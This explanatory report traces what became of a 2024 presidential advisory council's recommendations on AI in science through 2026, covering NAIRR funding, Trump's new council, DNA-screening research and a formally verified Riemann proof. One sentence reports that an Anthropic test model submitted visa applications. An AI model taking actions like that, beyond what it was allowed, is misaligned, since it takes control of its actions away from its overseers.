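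The statement could not be enforced, whereas an agency could refuse a grant to an applicant who did not submit an AI use plan. The statement proposed that the National Academies, which advise the government on science, set up a council to issue regularly updated guidance. It also opposed using AI in peer review, hiring and promotion, or funding decisions without careful human oversight.

In *Protecting Scientific Integrity in an Age of Generative AI*, a post on his website, Horvitz (2024) gave special attention to labeling AI-generated data. He illustrated the post with an AI-generated picture that carried a signed C2PA manifest, applying the method he had helped develop for news to science.

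### Company employees in the working group

Five of the ten members, including Banovetz, worked for companies. The other four worked for Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD and Google, which sell chips or computing services for AI, and a fully funded NAIRR would probably have bought both. Dally, of Nvidia, told the council that it was critical to authorize and fund NAIRR immediately. The recommendation might well have been the same without the company members, because the federal task force and the National Security Commission on AI, on which Horvitz served, had already made the case for NAIRR.

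The report's examples may all have been good ones, but it contains no statement of its members' interests. In its chapter on chip design, the council praised a "recently developed tool" for redesigning the standard parts from which engineers assemble a chip. Redesigning them can take about 80 person-months, and the tool cuts that effort by a factor of more than a thousand. The tool, NVCell2, came from Nvidia, which the text does not mention. The footnotes also cite a paper that Horvitz co-wrote and two Microsoft models, one for designing materials and a small language model called Phi-2. Blau and colleagues did include a statement of interests, which disclosed that Horvitz worked for an organization that develops AI.

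Federal ethics rules bar outside advisers who serve as "special government employees" from taking a substantial part in a "particular matter" that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of certain related people and organizations, according to NIH's *Overview of the Ethics Rules for Special Government Employees*. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Individual Waivers*, an agency can waive the ban for a committee member if it certifies that the need for the person's services outweighs the potential conflict. The council's report does not say whether its members had this status or whether any of them received a waiver. Advice as broad as a call to fund NAIRR may be too general to count as a particular matter. A short disclosure would have been useful even if no rule required it.

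There was still a good case for including people from industry. Companies had built most of the leading models, and their employees knew firsthand what the systems cost and where they failed. The White House text of Biden's order creating the council calls for members from outside the government. The National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), another federal body that issued recommendations on AI in science in May 2024, also included people from industry. NAIAC's *Harnessing AI for Scientific Progress* (2024) lists a Google executive as vice chair and a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic as a member.

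Some of PCAST's advice also conflicted with the interests of the largest AI companies. Shared data and capable small models would make scientists less dependent on those companies. Greene told the council that open-source models would help researchers avoid relying on a few private firms.

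## What became of the recommendations, 2025 to 2026

### The farewell letter

The council met for the last time on January 10, 2025, and released a farewell letter to Biden five days later. All 27 members, including Horvitz, signed PCAST's *Future Opportunities for Science and Technology to Impact the Nation* (2025).

The council's members told Biden in a letter that the government had implemented their advice on semiconductors and biomanufacturing, and that the Department of Homeland Security and industry leaders were advancing the performance goals from the study Horvitz co-led. On AI, they mentioned only their discussions with him and their report, and they credited his administration with the October 2023 order. Because members had good reason to list their successes in such a letter, they probably had none to report on the AI recommendations, which were less than nine months old.

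The council expected AI, combined with automated equipment, to speed up scientific discovery. It also expected AI's demand for electricity to make nuclear power essential. It complained that Congress had not funded Biden's requests for research and development. Several of the AI recommendations, especially NAIRR, depended on such funding.

Horvitz said at the January 10 meeting that AI and robots could spare scientists drudgery such as preparing reagents, and that AI could pick out the experiments most worth running, according to *Biden's PCAST Offers Parting Ideas on S&T Opportunities* (Zhang, 2025). He described early speed-ups of "orders of magnitude" and urged scientists in other fields to learn from them. Zhang's account includes no figures to support the speed-ups.

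Tao (2025) thought the next administration was unlikely to implement many of the council's recommendations directly. He expected them to have a slower influence through agencies and other institutions, and noted that the Biden administration had been the first to carry out several recommendations from President Obama's council. If he is right, it is too early to call any of the AI recommendations a failure. But longer delays also make it harder to distinguish the council's influence from that of other groups and people.

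### Trump's council

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. That ended the order's requirement that AI developers share safety test results with the government, and its instructions to agencies on content authentication. The April 2024 report, which President Biden had requested, remained available.

Three days later Trump set up a new PCAST through Executive Order 14177, which the White House still cites as the council's basis. It could have up to 24 members, with the president's science adviser and the White House "A.I. and Crypto Czar" as co-chairs, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025). Trump then appointed no members for 14 months. In February 2026 Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, and other House members complained that there were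 no recent public records of the council's progress or membership.

Trump appointed the first 13 members of his council on March 25, 2026 (White House, *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors*, 2026). Twelve were current or former executives, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Larry Ellison of Oracle. The only academic was John Martinis, a physicist at UC Santa Barbara who had shared a Nobel Prize the year before. Biden's council had 28 members, not counting the chairs, and 19 of them were academic researchers, according to Scientific American's *Trump's new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires*.

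Taylor (2026) points out in *White House Announces PCAST Members* that earlier councils usually drew their company members from heads of research and chief technology officers, as Biden did with Horvitz and Dally, while Trump mostly chose chief executives and founders. Lisa Su of AMD, who had been in the AI working group, was the only member of Biden's council to return. Nvidia and Google were represented again, by Jensen Huang and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, so Microsoft was the only one of the working group's four AI companies to lose its place. Apple and Amazon were also missing, according to the blog Daring Fireball's *Appointees to Trump's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026).

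Greene called Su and Martinis "outstanding, both in science and technology," but other scientists objected that the council had no biologist. Its next known recruit was former Attorney General Pam Bondi, whom co-chair David Sacks welcomed in May as an adviser on legal barriers to AI (MLex's *Former US AI czar welcomes Pam Bondi to presidential tech council* (2026)). By June, Sacks was stepping back from day-to-day work on the administration's AI policy, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

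The council got its first known AI assignment on October 15, 2026, when a White House task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, agreed to commission a PCAST report on AI risk (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The report is to cover cyber threats, including those to essential services; biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses; and who controls AI models and is accountable for them. The task force has 120 days for its own work, until mid-February 2027. It did not discuss new laws or rules at the October 15 meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The council had not published the report by early December 2026.

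Horvitz had pressed two of these subjects. His cyber-physical working group asked for a high-priority study of how adversaries could use AI, and he raised DNA screening at the April 2024 meeting. But no public evidence connects the new assignment to the old council. The task force had more immediate reasons to worry, since its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

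### NAIRR survives on a small budget

NAIRR is the working group's recommendation that has come closest to being carried out. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026. In 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF) invited proposals for a permanent operations center, which it called a critical first step from the pilot to a sustainable national program. Government Executive (2026) reported that the resulting center will make NAIRR a lasting part of NSF's research infrastructure.

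The San Diego Supercomputer Center will run it with an award of $35 million over five years, according to Bruch (2026). NSF describes its job as coordinating the organizations that supply resources, bringing together their computing, data and models, and operating the website researchers use to access them.

The award comes to $7 million a year. The federal task force whose plan the council endorsed had put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years, or about $433 million a year, roughly 60 times as much. The figures are not quite comparable, because the task force's budget also covered computing, while the center mainly organizes what others contribute. The council wanted Congress to fix this dependence on contributions, but NAIRR still relies heavily on them, from 13 federal agencies and 28 private-sector organizations. Microsoft was one of the original partners.

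NAIRR has still reached more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, in every state, according to NSF figures cited in Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit of the Trump administration's July 2025 AI strategy. The government has therefore adopted the council's proposal to keep and expand NAIRR, but not at the scale the council asked for. The council deserves little of the credit for NAIRR's survival, since others had made the case for it first.

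### The other four recommendations

Trump's AI Action Plan resembles the council's recommendation on federal data more than it adopts it. The plan calls for secure computing environments at NSF and the Department of Energy where researchers could work with restricted federal data, but that proposal does not itself give them access. The Wilson Center judged that by August 27, 2026, the administration had finished the public administrative work on only seven of the plan's 103 recommendations and partly carried out another 54. It could not verify 33 from public evidence.

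NSF has put $83 million into scientific data systems. One project, led by the Morgridge Institute for Research in Wisconsin, will build a "national data fabric" linking data repositories to computing resources, including NAIRR, according to CHTC (2026), a computing center at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. A biologist could find a large data set and send it to a suitable computer without arranging each step separately. The fabric would help with data that researchers may already use, but it doesn't settle who may see hospital records or tax returns.

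The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is the largest program resembling the council's third recommendation, for joint work by government laboratories, universities and companies. The Department of Energy is to work with outside partners to combine its laboratories' supercomputers, federal scientific data and AI models in a shared platform. The department's advice on the mission also comes from both universities and companies. According to the Office of Science Advisory Committee's *Agenda* (2026), Suresh Garimella of the University of Arizona and Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind were due to report on it for a subcommittee on July 17, 2026.

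The council would probably have approved of the design, but the design is more likely to have come from the ambitious proposals for AI in science that the department's own laboratories published in 2023, a year before the council's report. A large partnership also does not by itself meet the council's conditions, which included early agreement on intellectual property and safeguards for the public's goals.

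Responsible AI use plans have fared worst. No major federal funding agency appears to require them of applicants in general. In 2025 the National Institutes of Health adopted a rule that it will not consider applications substantially written by AI, but a chemist could comply with that rule without explaining how the laboratory would catch errors by the AI system choosing its compounds. The council had only asked agencies to consider requiring the plans, so they could decline without rejecting its advice outright.

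The same recommendation called for continued research on trustworthy AI. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has published evaluations of several Chinese models, including one done jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute on a model's hacking abilities. These are useful, but the council asked for broader work, including tests of accuracy and fairness that a scientist could use to decide whether to trust a model's output.

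The fifth recommendation was to support experiments with AI in the everyday work of science. NSF announced a $400 million network of "programmable cloud laboratories," with $380 million from NSF and the rest from philanthropy. Researchers send instructions to these laboratories over the internet, automated equipment carries out the experiment, and software can use the results to choose the next one. The network is close to what Horvitz described in January 2025, and it fits the council's advice because nobody has to use it. But the Wilson Center credits the network to Trump's Action Plan, and a shared enthusiasm for automated laboratories is weak evidence that the council influenced the plan.

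### DNA orders and AI-designed proteins

Outside the council, Horvitz pursued his concern about DNA synthesis screening. He co-wrote an October 2025 study in *Science*, which he lists on his website as the "Paraphrase project." The researchers, led by his Microsoft colleague Bruce Wittmann, examined whether DNA suppliers' screening software would still recognize dangerous proteins after AI had redesigned them.

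Screening often missed the redesigned proteins. The researchers told suppliers and software developers before publishing, and worked with them on updates that caught most, but not all, of the designs that had been missed. They placed the most sensitive details under controlled access. The team did all this on computers and made none of the proteins, so the study shows a weakness in screening but not that the redesigned proteins would have worked.

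The quick repair was voluntary, and it protects only customers of suppliers that screen. Government policy has moved more slowly. The Biden administration's 2024 screening framework remained after the order behind it ended, and the Wilson Center says it still applies to federally funded life sciences research. In May 2025, Trump told his science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and the Action Plan called for stronger enforcement and a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. By late August 2026, the Wilson Center had found neither a government-wide replacement with the enforcement the plan called for nor the information-sharing system, though it acknowledged that some of the work might not be public.

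This is the clearest case of Horvitz raising a problem at a council meeting and then helping to fix part of it. None of the work came from the April 2024 recommendations, which left out DNA orders.

### The forecasts and the Riemann hypothesis

The working group wrote in 2024 that people and AI work best together, partly because people can reason from much less data. Work in mathematics has since tested that claim. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model.

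A human expert, Alpöge, guided the approach, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," in remarks that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The council was thinking of AI that searches through possibilities while people supply the insight. That division of labor describes the beginning of this work better than the end, and by late 2026 it no longer described the best systems in mathematics.

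Tao's advice has held up better. In 2024 he recommended pairing AI with formal verification, in which a computer checks that every step of a proof follows from earlier ones. A language model can write a convincing argument that contains a mistake, but a proof checker will reject the faulty step, so mathematicians can use an unreliable model without having to trust it. They still have to check that the formal statement matches the theorem they want to prove.

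Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A version of 76,000 lines followed on November 25. At one line per second without sleep, a person would need more than six months to read the first version and less than a day to read the second. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reported computer checks that confirmed both versions.

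The other sciences have no equivalent of Lean. A computer can't certify that a material superconducts or that a drug is safe, so the council's advice to check AI against experiments still applies, and Greene's doubt about predicted materials remains. Automated laboratories could shorten the wait for results. If a laboratory could make all of half a million predicted materials, and tested 1,000 a day instead of the ten in the council's example, it would finish in about 16 months instead of 137 years.

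### Horvitz's views since leaving the council

Horvitz criticized a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI that Congress was considering in June 2025 and the new administration supported. The Guardian reported that he told a meeting of AI researchers that such bans would "hold us back." He argued that guidance, regulation and reliability controls can help the field advance faster. His employer, Microsoft, was reportedly lobbying for the ban alongside Google, Meta and Amazon.

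The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the ban. In December, Trump pursued much the same goal by setting up a process for identifying state AI laws to challenge, and in January 2026 the Justice Department created a task force to fight them in court.

Horvitz has remained optimistic about AI. At MIT on October 29, 2025, he said that it could help people live healthier lives if society made the right choices, according to The Tech's *Microsoft Chief Science Officer Dr. Eric Horvitz discusses the promises and perils* (2025). He also predicted that in 50 years transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, would look like a Franklin stove, an iron heater from the 1740s.

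He sounds more worried in "A Narrowing Window to Understand AI," an editorial in *Science* that he wrote with Robert West, a computer scientist at the Swiss university EPFL. They argue that AI is advancing faster than people's understanding of how it works, partly because AI systems now design and refine other AI systems. At the same time, the systems are getting better at modeling people, including their fears and need to belong, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*. Horvitz and West are concerned about losing the ability to understand the systems at all, whereas the April 2024 report treated opaque models mainly as an obstacle to checking scientific results.

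The editorial makes its argument without measurements, but Horvitz and West have also worked on a possible remedy called tandem training. During training, a weaker model intermittently takes over from a stronger one partway through an answer. The pair can succeed only if the weaker model can follow what the stronger one has written, so the stronger model learns to write more plainly. In early tests on school-level math problems, the stronger model dropped jargon and stayed accurate. That doesn't establish whether people could follow its writing as well as the weaker model did, and the method would have to work on far harder problems to help with a proof like Alpöge's.
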